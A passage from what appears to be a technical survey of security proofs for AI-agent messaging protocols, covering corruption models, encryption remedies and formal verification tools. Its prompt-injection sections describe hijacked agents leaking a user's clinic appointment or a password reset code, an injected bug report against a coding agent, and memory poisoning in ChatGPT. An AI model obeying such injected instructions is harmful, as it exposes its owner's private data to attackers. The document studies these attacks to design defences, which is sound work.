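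Nothing has leaked here, because Bob's agent was supposed to read b anyway. But the proof still fails, and the failure gets worse with longer messages. Suppose the simulator has shown a ciphertext for a 40-byte message (320 bits) and now must find a 256-bit key that decrypts it to the right text. Each key gives one text, so the keys can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^320 possible texts. For a random text, a suitable key therefore exists with probability at most 2^(−64), regardless of the simulator's computing power.

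MAGIQ's proof avoids the problem because its ideal channel gives the attacker no access to ciphertexts. The problem returns when TLS replaces that channel. The prototype encrypts its traffic using AES with 256-bit keys, and TLS normally uses one key for many messages. A proof that TLS realizes the channel against adaptive attackers would need one of the remedies below.

### Remedies and their costs

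Non-committing encryption, which Canetti and colleagues introduced, lets the simulator make ciphertexts that it can open as either 0 or 1. Unlike an ordinary scheme, a non-committing scheme has a few ciphertexts that are valid encryptions of both bits, but honest senders produce one with only negligible probability, so decryption works. The simulator produces one deliberately, together with two random-looking strings, one that makes the ciphertext look like an encryption of 0 and another that makes it look like an encryption of 1. Once the simulator learns b, it reveals the matching string.

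Canetti and colleagues used this tool to show that, assuming RSA is hard to break, parties who never erase anything can still compute any function securely if the adaptive attacker corrupts fewer than a third of them, or fewer than half with a modification. *Improved Non-Committing Encryption Schemes based on a General Complexity* gives a considerably more efficient construction from ordinary public-key encryption with one extra property. Such schemes still typically need public-key operations for every bit. A MAGIQ request of 0.56 KB has about 4,500 bits, so encrypting it this way would take thousands of operations. The cryptography for a request now takes 0.06 milliseconds.

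Non-committing encryption is also easy to misuse. *On Adaptively Secure Multiparty Computation with a Short CRS* identifies a subtle problem with using it in UC proofs, shows that the problem occurs in the published proof of another protocol, and gives a complete proof.

Erasure is much more efficient. Feldman, and independently Beaver and Haber, proposed that parties delete their encryption keys and random choices at the end of each round. An attacker who corrupts a party later can no longer check how the old ciphertexts were produced, so the simulator doesn't have to generate keys and random choices consistent with them.

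But nobody can verify from outside that a party has erased anything. Canetti and colleagues mention operating systems that mark memory as free without overwriting it, or take regular snapshots in case of a crash. A language-model agent also needs the earlier conversation to write its next message, so the text stays in its working context after the agent has erased its keys. Accountability conflicts with erasure too, since Bob's agent can't delete a request and also keep it as evidence.

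The third remedy is a random oracle that the simulator can program. Suppose the agents share a key K and encrypt message number i by XORing it with the hash of K and i. The simulator first shows a random ciphertext, say 0110. When it learns that the message was 1010, it sets the hash to 1100, so that the ciphertext decrypts to the right message. This works unless the attacker has already queried the oracle on that input, which would require guessing K. The counting argument no longer applies because the oracle's answers act as additional key material of unlimited length.

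MAGIQ's global oracle allows programming. It also lets a session's parties ask whether someone programmed a given answer, but the simulator relays these questions for corrupted agents and can falsely answer no. The remedy still doesn't apply directly to MAGIQ, because MAGIQ encrypts its traffic with AES and quantum attackers make programming harder to justify.

All these remedies assume that honest parties make their random choices honestly. Canetti and colleagues also considered "honest-looking" parties, which deviate internally but pass every outside test. For example, an agent that should publish a random number could instead publish a commitment to its secret input that looks random. A simulator that didn't know the input would later have to explain the number as a commitment to it. They showed that the usual simulator, which runs the attacker as a sealed program, can't be used to prove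 any non-trivial protocol adaptively secure with such parties, even over perfectly secure channels, unless a trusted dealer helps beforehand. An agent whose maker keeps the seed of its random number generator for debugging would be honest-looking in this sense.

*Two-Round Adaptively Secure MPC from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, by Garg and Polychroniadou, describes adaptive security as particularly hard to achieve when the attacker can corrupt any number of parties and honest parties may fail to erase their internal state. Before this paper, no protocol for general computation with a fixed number of rounds was known in this setting, even for two parties who follow the rules. MAGIQ also allows any number of corrupted agents, but its tasks are simpler than computing an arbitrary function, so an adaptive proof might need much less machinery.

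### Protocols that fail only against adaptive attackers

Canetti and colleagues give an example in which the difference between static and adaptive corruption allows a real attack and doesn't just make the proof harder. In a version with illustrative numbers, a company with 10,000 agents picks 50 of them at random, splits a master key so that all 50 shares are needed to recover it, and publishes the list of holders. The attacker can corrupt 2,500 agents.

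A static attacker has to choose its 2,500 agents before the company draws the list of 50 holders, so the probability that it corrupts all 50 is below (1/4)^50, or 2^(−100). The scheme could therefore be proved secure against static corruption, but an adaptive attacker can read the list, corrupt those 50 agents and obtain the key.

In 2001 Canetti, Damgård and three colleagues found that, under a standard stand-alone definition, static and adaptive security are equivalent against passive attackers if the number of parties grows no faster than the logarithm of the security parameter. With more parties, adaptive security is strictly stronger. Against active attackers it is strictly stronger for any number of parties, so having only two agents in an A-session doesn't make the two notions equivalent for MAGIQ.

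In 2002, Nielsen found another kind of separation. He used a counting argument like the one above to prove that no encryption scheme in which the sender transmits a single ciphertext, without further interaction, can be non-committing for an unlimited amount of text. A simple scheme can do this with a programmable random oracle. The result also shows how heavily a proof can depend on programming the oracle, which is impossible with a real hash function.

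An adaptive attacker on MAGIQ would have something like the published list, because the authorization functionality reveals which agents receive permission to contact each other. The attacker could then choose a coordinator with many responders and corrupt it.

### A takeover after message 4

Suppose Alice's calendar agent has a message budget of 10 for a session with Bob's. Alice has signed ρ₁₀, the end of the hash chain, and the handshake counts as the first message. Bob's time limit is ten minutes.

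| Time | Event | Value released | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Handshake | ρ₉ | 9 |
| 12:01 | First request | ρ₈ | 8 |
| 12:02 | New TLS connection, second request | ρ₇ | 7 |
| 12:03 | Third request | ρ₆ | 6 |
| 12:04 | The attacker takes over Alice's agent | | 6 |
| 12:10 | Bob's agent ends the session | | |

At 12:04 the attacker obtains:

- the agent's long-term private keys, one for signing and one for TLS;
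- the session key, and the encryption keys of the open TLS connection;
- the six unused chain values, ρ₅ to ρ₀;
- any unused authorization tokens for other sessions;
- the contents of the model's context, including Alice's task and the conversation so far, and the agent's access to her calendar.

Alice's own signing key stays out of reach if her trusted hardware works.

The budget still restricts the attacker, because Bob's honest agent will accept at most six more messages on this chain, and none after 12:10. But the attacker writes those messages, they pass every check, and one message could contain Alice's whole calendar. If Alice's software signs new chains on request, the attacker can also open new sessions with other agents on her contact list, up to the Provider's limits.

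The earlier messages are exposed too if their text is still in the agent's context, as it normally would be. If the agent had erased the text but the attacker had recorded the network traffic, the attacker could decrypt the requests from 12:02 and 12:03, because the agent still holds the keys of that connection. The handshake and the first request would stay secret, provided that both ends had deleted the keys of the first connection.

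Once the errors in the functionalities are corrected, the static theorem still provides some guarantees for each half of this session. Until 12:04 the attacker had corrupted nobody, so the theorem for two honest agents applies to an execution that stops at that moment. For the limits that protect Bob, we can pretend that the attacker controlled Alice's agent from the beginning and ran its honest program until 12:04. Bob's agent receives the same messages either way, so the theorem's guarantees against a corrupted initiator still hold.

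The theorem does not support claims that connect the two halves. These include claims that text the agent has erased stays secret after the takeover, that a record of the first four messages remains trustworthy evidence, and that the session can safely continue if Alice regains control at 12:06. Any of these might be true of a carefully built protocol, but proving them requires an adaptive or mobile model.

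### Forward security

Forward security means that stealing an agent's long-term keys does not reveal the keys of its past sessions. Avizheh and colleagues claim this property for MAGIQ but leave the proof to future work.

The claim is plausible. The two random values that determine the session key are sent inside TLS. In the prototype, each TLS connection sets up its encryption with fresh secrets and uses the long-term keys only for signing. Someone who later steals the signing keys therefore can't decrypt recorded traffic if both ends have deleted the fresh secrets.

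A proof would need a functionality that reveals an agent's long-term keys to the attacker after a session ends but keeps the session key secret. It would also need an ideal channel with the same behaviour and a proof that post-quantum TLS realizes that channel. The remaining step is simple, because if the first random value has 256 bits and the attacker knows nothing about it, an attacker making q classical hash queries finds the session key with probability at most about q/2^256.

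The printed protocol does not require the agents to delete the session key or the random values used to derive it. It does require them to delete chain values after use, but this gives no protection, because anyone who steals ρ₅ can hash it to recover ρ₆ and then every later value. Avizheh and colleagues define forward security only against the theft of long-term credentials, so it would hold even for an agent that stores every conversation in plain text.

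Signatures have a version of this property. Buchmann, Dahmen and Hülsing, who introduced the XMSS signature scheme in 2011, called it forward secure because a thief can't sign with one-time keys the owner has already used and destroyed. Software that can recompute all the one-time keys from one stored seed loses this protection. The thief could then forge an opening message that appears to date from before the takeover, which would undermine the evidence MAGIQ is meant to provide.

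### Defending the static assumption

Avizheh and colleagues defend static corruption as a common simplification in UC analyses, citing three works. They are right that it is common, and a static proof is usually a sensible first step. But one of the three works, by Canetti, Sarkar and Wang (2020), has "adaptive security" in its title, so cryptographers have gone further for some tasks. The other two concern fair exchange of digital goods and password login over TLS, which are relatively brief interactions, whereas a calendar agent may accumulate months of its owner's conversations.

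A better argument is that sessions are short. If a session lasts one minute, few takeovers will happen during it, so we could treat corruption as fixed at the start. The UC framework's formal rule for static corruption allows this reading, because a machine can be corrupted only when it first becomes active, and each session has its own machines.

MAGIQ's sessions are not separate enough for this argument to work. Suppose Alice's agent starts a session with Carol's agent while its session with Bob's agent is still open. An attacker who corrupts Alice's agent at the start of the new session also gets the keys and conversation from the session with Bob's agent. For Bob, the corruption happens mid-session. The argument would hold only if an agent's sessions never overlapped and it erased the keys and conversation from each one before starting the next. An attacker can also wait for a valuable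 session, so it is not very reassuring that most sessions are safe.

Longer sessions require less cryptographic work, which gives owners a reason to prefer them. Avizheh and colleagues consider session lifetimes from one minute to one day. For a coordinator with 15 responders, they calculate that moving from one-minute to one-hour sessions cuts its daily cryptographic work from about 175 seconds to under 3 seconds.

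The third defence is to guess the corrupted agents in advance. Suppose that for every fixed set of corrupted agents, some bad event has probability at most ε, such as Bob's agent accepting an eleventh message. Given an adaptive attacker, we guess at the start which of the N agents it will eventually corrupt. We corrupt those agents immediately and run their honest programs until the attacker asks for them. There are 2^N possible sets, so the guess is right with probability 2^(−N), and

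Pr[bad event, adaptive attacker] ≤ 2^N · ε.

| Agents | Bound if ε = 2^(−128) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2^(−126) |
| 20 | 2^(−108) |
| 100 | 2^(−28) |
| 128 | 1, which guarantees nothing |

The loss is trivial for one A-session, but for a company's agents it is too large for the bound to be useful. The master-key example shows that the loss can be real, since adaptive choice there raised the attacker's chance of success from below 2^(−100) to certainty. MAGIQ doesn't limit the number of corruptions, but such a limit would greatly reduce the loss. If the attacker can corrupt at most two of 1,000 agents, there are 500,501 possible sets of corrupted agents, and the loss is only about 2^19.

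Some steps of a proof don't require guessing the whole set of corrupted agents. To bound the probability of a forged signature, for example, the reduction can guess only the agent whose signature the attacker will forge, and abort if the attacker corrupts that agent first. This loses a factor of N, as in the earlier reduction.

Guessing the corrupted set is useful for bounding failure events inside a proof, but it can't turn a static simulator into an adaptive UC simulator. With two agents, the guess is right one time in four. When it is wrong, the environment may detect the simulation, and the simulator can't rewind the environment to try again. Even a correct guess doesn't solve the commitment problem. If the environment will corrupt Bob's agent at 12:04, the simulator must produce the ciphertexts before then, but the functionality reveals the agent's messages only on corruption.

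The argument can't establish forward security either, because it treats the agent as corrupted from the start, and a static definition doesn't protect a corrupted agent's secrets.

### Long-lived, copied and new agents

A security theorem that assumes static corruption is less informative the longer an agent runs. If an attacker takes over Alice's agent on day 300, the theorem does not guarantee that conversations from the first 299 days stay secret afterwards. The attacker also keeps a copy of the agent's keys after Alice regains control of it. Her software could sign new keys for the agent, but MAGIQ has no operation for revoking the old ones.

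Avizheh and colleagues let the attacker copy a corrupted agent, but copying doesn't allow any extra messages in the session with Bob's agent, because all the copies hold the same six chain values and Bob's agent accepts each value only once. The copies can't use the chain with Carol's agent either, because every link contains the name of Bob's agent. To appear as a separate agent, a copy would need a new registration from its owner, who is a trusted party in MAGIQ.

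Copies of an honest agent are more dangerous. Suppose Bob runs three copies of his agent behind one network address to handle the load, and each keeps its own list of used tokens. Alice's corrupted agent can send the same opening message to all three. Each copy finds the token unused and the chain valid, so together they accept 30 messages on a budget of 10. To prevent this, Bob's copies would have to share one list. They would also need separate stocks of one-time signature keys.

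If the attacker must choose its victims before the execution starts, it isn't clear how it could choose an agent that Alice creates later. The UC framework's formal rule resolves this by letting the attacker decide whether to corrupt an agent at the moment the agent becomes active, using everything the attacker has seen so far. A simulator can handle this fairly easily because it learns whether the new agent is corrupted before that agent sends anything. MAGIQ's proof could probably adopt the rule with few changes, since its simulator already generates the agents' keys one registration at a time.

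An agent may also start helper programs that have no registration of their own. In Hofheinz and Shoup's framework these would be subroutines, and an attacker who controls the agent may take them over as well. If the attacker gets in through a helper, the whole agent counts as corrupted, and the static theorem applies only if the break-in happened before execution began.

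## Prompt injection and the limits of the corruption model

An honest party in a UC proof follows its program, and a corrupted party does whatever the attacker wants. A language-model agent can do both at once, even with its keys secure. Its program passes a peer's message to a model and sends back the answer, and the model may follow an attacker's instruction hidden in the message.

### A hijack that no environment can detect

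Suppose Bob wants his calendar agent to tell other people when he is free and nothing else. Alice's agent has permission to contact it and sends a correctly authenticated request within its budget. In the request, Alice's agent asks whether Bob is free on Tuesday at three and says that the booking system needs the titles of all his appointments that week. Bob's agent replies that he is free and lists the titles, including one for a visit to a cancer clinic.

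MAGIQ's theorem would not rule this out even if someone corrected the errors in its functionalities. The argument goes as follows.

1. If a protocol UC-realizes a functionality, anything an environment can observe happens with almost the same probability in the real and ideal executions.
2. The A-session functionality, F_Ases, produces the reply of Bob's honest agent by running that agent's own code.
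3. The code includes a language model, which may obey text that Alice's agent sends.
4. The reply with the appointment titles is therefore about as likely in the ideal execution as in the real one.

So the theorem can be true while Bob's agent gives away his private appointments.

An environment could test for the disclosure by putting a random word in the title of Wednesday's appointment and outputting 1 if the word appears in the reply. If the model obeys such requests nine times in ten, the environment outputs 1 with probability 0.9 in both executions, so its advantage is zero. Environments could expose MAGIQ's counting errors because the protocol and the functionality behaved differently, but here they behave the same.

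The disclosure is also consistent with MAGIQ's security goals. The Provider authorized the contact, both agents stayed within their budgets, and the reply arrived unaltered. Avizeh and colleagues define confidentiality as keeping messages private to the agents that exchange them, which include Alice's agent. The attacker does not need to control Alice's agent. If her agent is honest but copies the instruction from a web page, no agent is corrupted and the theorem for two honest agents applies in full.

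Moving the language models out of F_Ases and into the environment would not help, because F_Ases would then receive the list of appointments as input and deliver it like any other message.

The argument depends on the model sometimes obeying its peer. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks by tailoring their attacks to each one. MAGIQ assumes that agents have "trusted direct access to an LLM engine", but this seems to mean only that nobody tampers with the connection to the model.

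### Counting the hijacked agent as corrupted

We could instead count Bob's agent as corrupted, since a corrupted agent may send anything. MAGIQ's contact lists and budgets then limit the damage. If Bob's agent may contact three honest agents, with two sessions each and ten messages per session, the attacker can make it send them at most 60 messages.

However, a single message can hold a week of appointments. In Dongol's Budget Race example, an agent stays within its message limit but still causes harm. The agent has access to its owner's calendar and a password reset code, and may send one message. It is supposed to send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email requests a meeting and also asks for the reset code. The model obeys the second request first, so the agent uses its one message to send the reset code instead of the calendar. The attack fails if the agent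 sends its message before reading the email, but Bob's agent can't answer a question before reading it. MAGIQ's limits also cover only messages between agents, so they don't stop a hijacked agent from using Bob's email or web browser.

Counting Bob's agent as corrupted preserves guarantees mainly for the other parties. A UC functionality normally gives the attacker whatever a corrupted party knows, so Bob loses any guarantee that his calendar stays private. The takeover also happens mid-session, which MAGIQ's static corruption model does not allow.

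Each agent in a session reads text from the other, so an attacker might hijack both. If we count both as corrupted, MAGIQ does not guarantee any limits on their session. This is too pessimistic, because an injection changes what the model writes but need not affect the code that counts messages or the keys used to sign them.

### Keeping keys and checks outside the model

Suppose each agent has a language model that proposes messages and a separate guard program that holds the keys, checks signatures and counts messages. The guards can enforce the budgets even if an attacker hijacks both models. In UC terms, each guard is an honest party and its model is part of the environment. A theorem about two honest parties must hold for all inputs, including those from a hijacked model.

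This requires that the injection can't reach the guard. In MAGIQ, trusted hardware protects the software that signs for the owner, but each agent stores its own private keys locally. If Bob's agent has a tool that can read the key file, an injected instruction could make the agent send the keys to the attacker.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of security layers for existing agent protocols in which a trusted program, the kernel, generates and holds the agent's private key. The rest of the agent can request a signature from the kernel but can't read the key. The kernel can protect the key with file permissions during testing, the operating system's key store in production, or a hardware enclave for high-stakes uses. File permissions help only if the agent's tools run under a different account from the kernel.

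A central registry also signs an identity card that lists all the permissions the agent may ever have. Sessions and delegation can narrow them but never widen them. An injection therefore can't give Bob's agent new permissions, and once the injection stops influencing the model, the attacker has no copied key to use elsewhere.

The hijacked agent can still ask the kernel to sign a harmful message. If Bob's agent may read his calendar and answer Alice's agent, a reply containing his appointments is within its permissions. The identity card ties the agent to its developer, code, operator and place of deployment, and all four are still valid because the injection changed none of them.

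Zou and colleagues list six threats that motivate their design, including impersonation, excessive delegation and agents denying their actions, but not prompt injection. They call their work a positioning paper and leave the cryptographic proofs and performance tests to later publications. They make a reasonable case for keeping the key in the kernel, but have not yet shown how well the whole design works.

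*PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages; Ghosh, 2026) assumes that the attacker fully controls the sending agent through prompt injection or malicious code. A separate signer holds all the keys and records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent can't write to.

In Ghosh's main example, one agent asks another to refund 120 dollars on order 81. The sender claims that Alice approved refunds of up to 200 dollars for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular website. It attaches log records to support each claim. The receiver checks the records and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

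An agent's own report is never enough to prove a claim. The receiver also can't rely on the names in the log, because agents name their own calls. For example, Alice may have approved a call that only read a file but that the agent named "refund-81-approved", so the receiver has to check what she approved.

Ghosh proves that a claim counts as proven only if records from a party other than the agent establish it, under the following assumptions:

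- the signatures and hash functions are secure;
- the signer is honest and the agent can't control it;
- the services that run tools and report the results are honest;
- the signer's and receiver's clocks roughly agree, and all copies of the receiver share one record of past messages.

Ghosh also tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 were false in some way, for instance in their claims, evidence or authority. PCM accepted 10 of the 712, or 1.4%. Plain A2A accepted all 712, and models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. In each of PCM's 10 errors, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the tests had failed. The size of the gap is unsurprising, because Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, and A2A was never meant to check such claims.

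PCM does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing permissions it has. If Alice's approval covers up to 200 dollars, the agent can request 200 instead of 120, and every check will pass. PCM would not protect Bob's appointments either, because the list his agent sends is true.

### A reference agent that never obeys

Preventing this disclosure requires a stricter specification of what the agent may do. Bob could write a functionality that lets his agent reveal free times but not appointment titles, but he would need a similar rule for every task. Dongol avoids this by deriving the rule from the task.

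The method applies to agents that plan before they read untrusted content. A trusted planner fixes the list of tool calls and outputs that the task needs, based on the owner's request. The language model carries out steps such as summarising an email, and a monitor allows or denies every tool call and every attempt to read untrusted content. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

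A leak consists of two runs in which the owner's secrets differ, the attacker sends the same content, and the attacker observes different results. The agent is relatively secure if

**for every leak between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ in the real agent, the reference agent also has a leak between σ₁ and σ₂.**

The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real ones, but the attacker may send them different content.

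In the example Meeting Reply, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the model follows it. The agent still counts as secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting. The agent would fail noninterference, an older standard under which Alice's secrets must not affect what the attacker sees.

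In Reset Code, the agent also has access to a password reset code, and the injection asks for that too. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so relative security fails. Bob's appointment titles are similar if his agent's plan is to reveal only free times. Anyone questioning the reference agent can't distinguish two calendars with the same free times and different titles, but the hijacked agent reveals the difference.

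The definition can be too lenient. Suppose an agent's task is to tell the attacker whether one guess at a four-digit PIN is correct, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN. The attacker could already tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so the agent still counts as relatively secure. But a single guess normally rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities, while the injection reveals the PIN. Dongol also defines a stricter, "uniform" version, which rejects this agent because it does not allow the attacker's input to the reference agent to depend on the secret.

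### The fence theorem

Dongol's simplest defence, a fence, takes tools away from the agent when it first reads untrusted content. Suppose Alice's agent looks up her account number, then reads an email and summarises it for her. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web page from the attacker's server with the account number in the URL. Following it would send the attacker the number, but with a fence the monitor withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email, so the injected call fails.

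The fence theorem generalizes this example. If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call and never gives it back, then every plan is relatively secure, under these conditions:

- Each injection makes a single tool call. A longer injected program could overwrite a value that the plan later sends.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It can't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers, though it can put secrets in the call.
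- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's visible calls, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.
- The run ends. For agents that run forever, the theorem also requires that the model can't keep obeying injected instructions without end.

In the proof, the reference agent waits whenever the real agent makes an injected call. The monitor denies the call and the attacker sees nothing, so the two agents can stay synchronized. Each real run therefore matches a reference run with the same secrets, attacker inputs and observations. This match also satisfies the uniform definition.

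The theorem assumes that the model can reach tools and untrusted content only through the monitor, and that the attacker can't write to sources the agent trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders therefore can't count as trusted, which would be a problem for many calendar agents.

The fence also blocks legitimate uses of a tool. Bob's agent must answer Alice's agent after reading its request, so a fence on the tool that sends messages would make Bob's agent useless. Relative security doesn't rule this out, because the reference agent has the same monitor and becomes equally useless. UC has a similar weakness, since a protocol that never sends anything can realize F_refund.

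Dongol gives verdicts for 25 small test agents, backed by about 31,600 lines of proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Claude Code, an AI system, helped write the proofs, and Isabelle checked all of them. Ten agents are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on what the attacker can see or how the model or runtime behaves. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in that example.

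| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks | A worst-case model obeys marked text too |
| Block sending after the agent reads the email | Leaks | The model can obey before the block starts |
| Block sending before the agent reads the email | Secure | The monitor denies every injected message |
| Let the owner approve the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks | The injected message can use the approval |
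| Let the owner approve the exact text | Secure unless the attacker can observe timing | Only approved text goes out |

Having Bob approve the exact text of each reply would work better for his agent than a fence, because the agent could still reply after reading a request. But Bob would have to read every reply and notice any appointment titles in it.

Dongol also models reported attacks on real systems. In one, an attacker posted a bug report telling a coding agent to publish private data as a proposed change to a public project. A fence on the tool for proposing changes would stop this, but might also stop the agent from fixing the bug. In another, an attacker stored an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and ChatGPT reloaded it in later conversations. Starting a new session doesn't prevent this unless the monitor also treats the memory as untrusted.

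### Reference agents and ideal functionalities

The reference agent and an ideal functionality both serve as a standard for judging a real system, but they allow different things.

| | UC with F_Ases | Relative security |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A trusted program that runs the agents' own code | An agent with the same plan and monitor that never obeys untrusted content |
| Who compares | An environment that sees the attacker's view and the honest parties' outputs | An attacker who sees certain tool calls |
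| Bob's agent reveals his appointment titles | Allowed, because the ideal execution does it too | Forbidden if the plan would never reveal them |
| Network attacks and forged signatures | Covered | Not modelled |
| Combining secure parts | The composition theorem applies | The result may be insecure |

Dongol gives a simple example of the last difference. The agent that summarises Alice's email is relatively secure with only the email tool or only the web tool, but it leaks if it has both.

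We could try to combine the two approaches by making F_Ases run reference versions of honest agents. The environment would then detect Bob's hijacked reply, because the titles would never appear in the ideal execution. It could also detect an injection that reveals no secret but makes his agent report a false meeting time. A simulator could still account for Meeting Reply by turning the injected instruction into a genuine meeting request, as long as the honest parties' outputs stayed the same. In the PIN example, the simulator would have to choose its guess without knowing the PIN, so it would almost always fail.

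This functionality would be hard to write for a real language model. Dongol represents the model's proper work, such as summarising an email, as a mathematical function that both agents share. To specify Bob's agent, somebody would have to define what the model would have written if it had ignored the instruction but still answered the rest of the request.

Relative security also covers only leaks. If an injection makes Bob's agent cancel a meeting or accept a bad offer without revealing any secret, the agent can still count as secure. Dongol also excludes side channels, planner mistakes and estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed.

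Three further exclusions prevent the analysis from applying directly to MAGIQ's A-sessions. It does not cover systems of several agents, or tools whose replies depend on what the agent asked, whereas Bob's agent chooses its reply in response to Alice's request. It also excludes agents that choose each step as they go, because they have no fixed plan from which to build a reference agent. Alice's agent may be of this kind, since F_Ases lets it decide on each request after reading the previous response.

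## Other ways to prove agent protocols secure

Most security proofs for protocols do not use UC. SAGA and AITH check their agent protocols with automated tools, while SUDP gives a hand-written proof based on games like EUF-CMA. All three proofs cover things that MAGIQ's UC proof leaves out, but they also have gaps that UC can fill.

### Perfect cryptography and every possible trace

The proofs for SAGA and AITH use the symbolic model, which Dolev and Yao introduced in the early 1980s and which treats cryptography as perfect. A message is a formula instead of a string of bits. Encrypting m under the key k gives senc(m, k), and the only way to recover m from it is to decrypt with k, using the equation sdec(senc(m, k), k) = m. An attacker without k can copy the ciphertext or put it inside another message but learns nothing about m. According to *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif*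 (Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann, 2026), the attacker also knows all public values and can read everything the parties send, generate fresh values, apply any function to what it knows, and send the result to anyone.

A protocol in this model is a set of rules that turn some facts into others. Some facts are permanent, such as a long-term key, and others can be used only once. Suppose Bob allows Alice's agent two sessions. The model can start with two single-use facts Permit(Alice, Bob), and the Provider's rule consumes one for each token it issues. After two tokens, the rule no longer applies. Each step also records an event, and the sequence of events is called a trace.

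A security property is a formula that must hold on every trace. For MAGIQ's authorization tokens, we could write:

**for all agents x and y, if y accepts a session from x at time i, then the Provider authorized x to contact y at some earlier time j.**

MAGIQ prints two tokens, and the shorter one omits the initiator's name. Given that token, a tool should find the trace in which an allowed agent passes its token to an excluded one. The analyst doesn't have to think of this attack beforehand, or write an ideal functionality and a simulator.

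The leading tools, Tamarin and ProVerif, cover any number of sessions, whereas AgentThread's search stops after twelve operations. Because there are infinitely many possible traces, the tools analyze whole families of them at once. No program can answer every security question about unlimited sessions, so each tool makes a trade-off. ProVerif simplifies the model, so it is fast but sometimes reports attacks that the real protocol would not allow. Tamarin reports no false attacks, but it may run forever or need human guidance.

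Morio and colleagues compared Tamarin and ProVerif by automatically translating 121 Tamarin models for ProVerif. For models without XOR, both tools gave a definite result on 238 properties, and their results matched on 237. The translation had already flagged the remaining property as incomplete. ProVerif was faster in 316 of 344 comparable cases, typically by a factor of nearly seven.

### What the SAGA proof covers

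In SAGA, the agent that initiates contact first gets one of the responding agent's one-time keys from the Provider. The two agents use it to derive a shared key, and the responder encrypts an access token under that key. The token has an expiry time and a request limit. It also contains the initiator's public key, so a thief can't use it under another identity.

Syros and colleagues modelled the protocol in two symbolic tools, ProVerif and Verifpal. Their attacker can intercept and fabricate any message but can't break the cryptography. They proved that agent registration is authentic, and that communication between agents is authentic and secret. In ProVerif, authentication usually means that if Bob's agent accepts a message as coming from Alice's agent, Alice's agent sent it. Secrecy usually means that the attacker can never derive the message.

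Neither property covers SAGA's limits on use. A version of SAGA whose tokens never expired could still keep communication authentic and secret. Syros and colleagues support the limits with an informal argument and tests of eight attacks on their prototype. For example, Bob's agent rejected expired tokens and tokens stolen from another agent. It accepted a malicious agent with a valid token, as expected, but only until the quota ran out. Such tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of, a gap that MAGIQ's functionalities are meant to fill.

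SAGA's threat model also assumes that the Provider follows the protocol. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* drops this assumption and demonstrates several attacks. For example, a compromised Provider can hand out extra one-time keys, or skip the check that a new owner is a real person, so that nobody can trace what that owner's agents do. These attacks don't contradict SAGA's proof, which assumes an honest Provider.

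Replicating the Provider across servers that must agree on each operation prevents the attacks, but it cuts throughput on the most common requests to about 1% of SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs preserves about 95% of that throughput, and having agents send it test requests preserves about 85%. Both methods detect misbehaviour only after it happens, and neither catches every kind. MAGIQ also trusts its Provider, so its UC theorem would not rule out such attacks.

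### AITH and the timing of revocation

*AITH* (Chen, 2026) addresses a different task, delegating authority from a person to an AI agent that runs continuously. The owner signs one certificate with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme. A program called the Boundary Engine then makes six checks on each action, covering hard constraints, rate limits and conditions for asking a human. If the owner revokes the certificate, the system sends a notice that should take effect within one second.

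Chen checked five security theorems in Tamarin against the standard symbolic attacker. A theorem about revocation might take this form:

**if the Boundary Engine accepts an action under certificate c at time i, then it had not received a revocation of c before i.**

This formula concerns only the order of events. Tamarin does not measure the time between them, so such a proof can't establish the one-second limit, which depends on the network and the software. Within that limit, an agent that performs 100 actions a second could perform up to 100 more after its owner revokes the certificate.

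Expiry times leave a longer gap. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a proof by Parakhin that when revocation relies on expiry, the number of unauthorized operations grows with the agent's speed times the token's lifetime. The same agent with a 60-second token could perform 6,000 unauthorized actions. If the token needs renewal after 50 actions, the limit is 50 at any speed. SAGA's tokens limit both lifetime and number of actions.

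Chen offers the Tamarin model on request. Anyone relying on the theorems should probably ask for it, because Tamarin checks that a property holds in a model but not that the model matches the software.

### SUDP and the use of a secret

Agents often hold passwords or API keys, so one successful prompt injection can give an attacker lasting access to an account. In *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the agent never holds these secrets. A separate program, the custodian, stores them encrypted and uses them only for operations the owner has approved.

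Suppose Alice's support agent wants to refund Carol 120 dollars through a payment company's website.

1. The agent proposes an operation o, which specifies the refund, an expiry time and how many times the custodian may perform it.
2. The custodian picks a fresh random value r and sends o and r to Alice's phone.
3. The phone displays o. If Alice approves, her passkey signs β = H(label, r, H(o)), where the label is a fixed string that keeps these signatures separate from others. The passkey also produces a key that unlocks the stored secret.
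4. The phone sends the signature and the key to the custodian over an encrypted channel that the agent can't read.
5. The custodian checks the signature, marks r as used, unlocks the secret and orders the refund. The agent receives only the result.

The attacker controls the agent and the network. Yu and colleagues' main theorem includes this property:

**every operation that the custodian performs carries a valid signature by the owner's registered key on β, has the same effect as the operation o in β, and stays within the expiry time and number of uses stated in o.**

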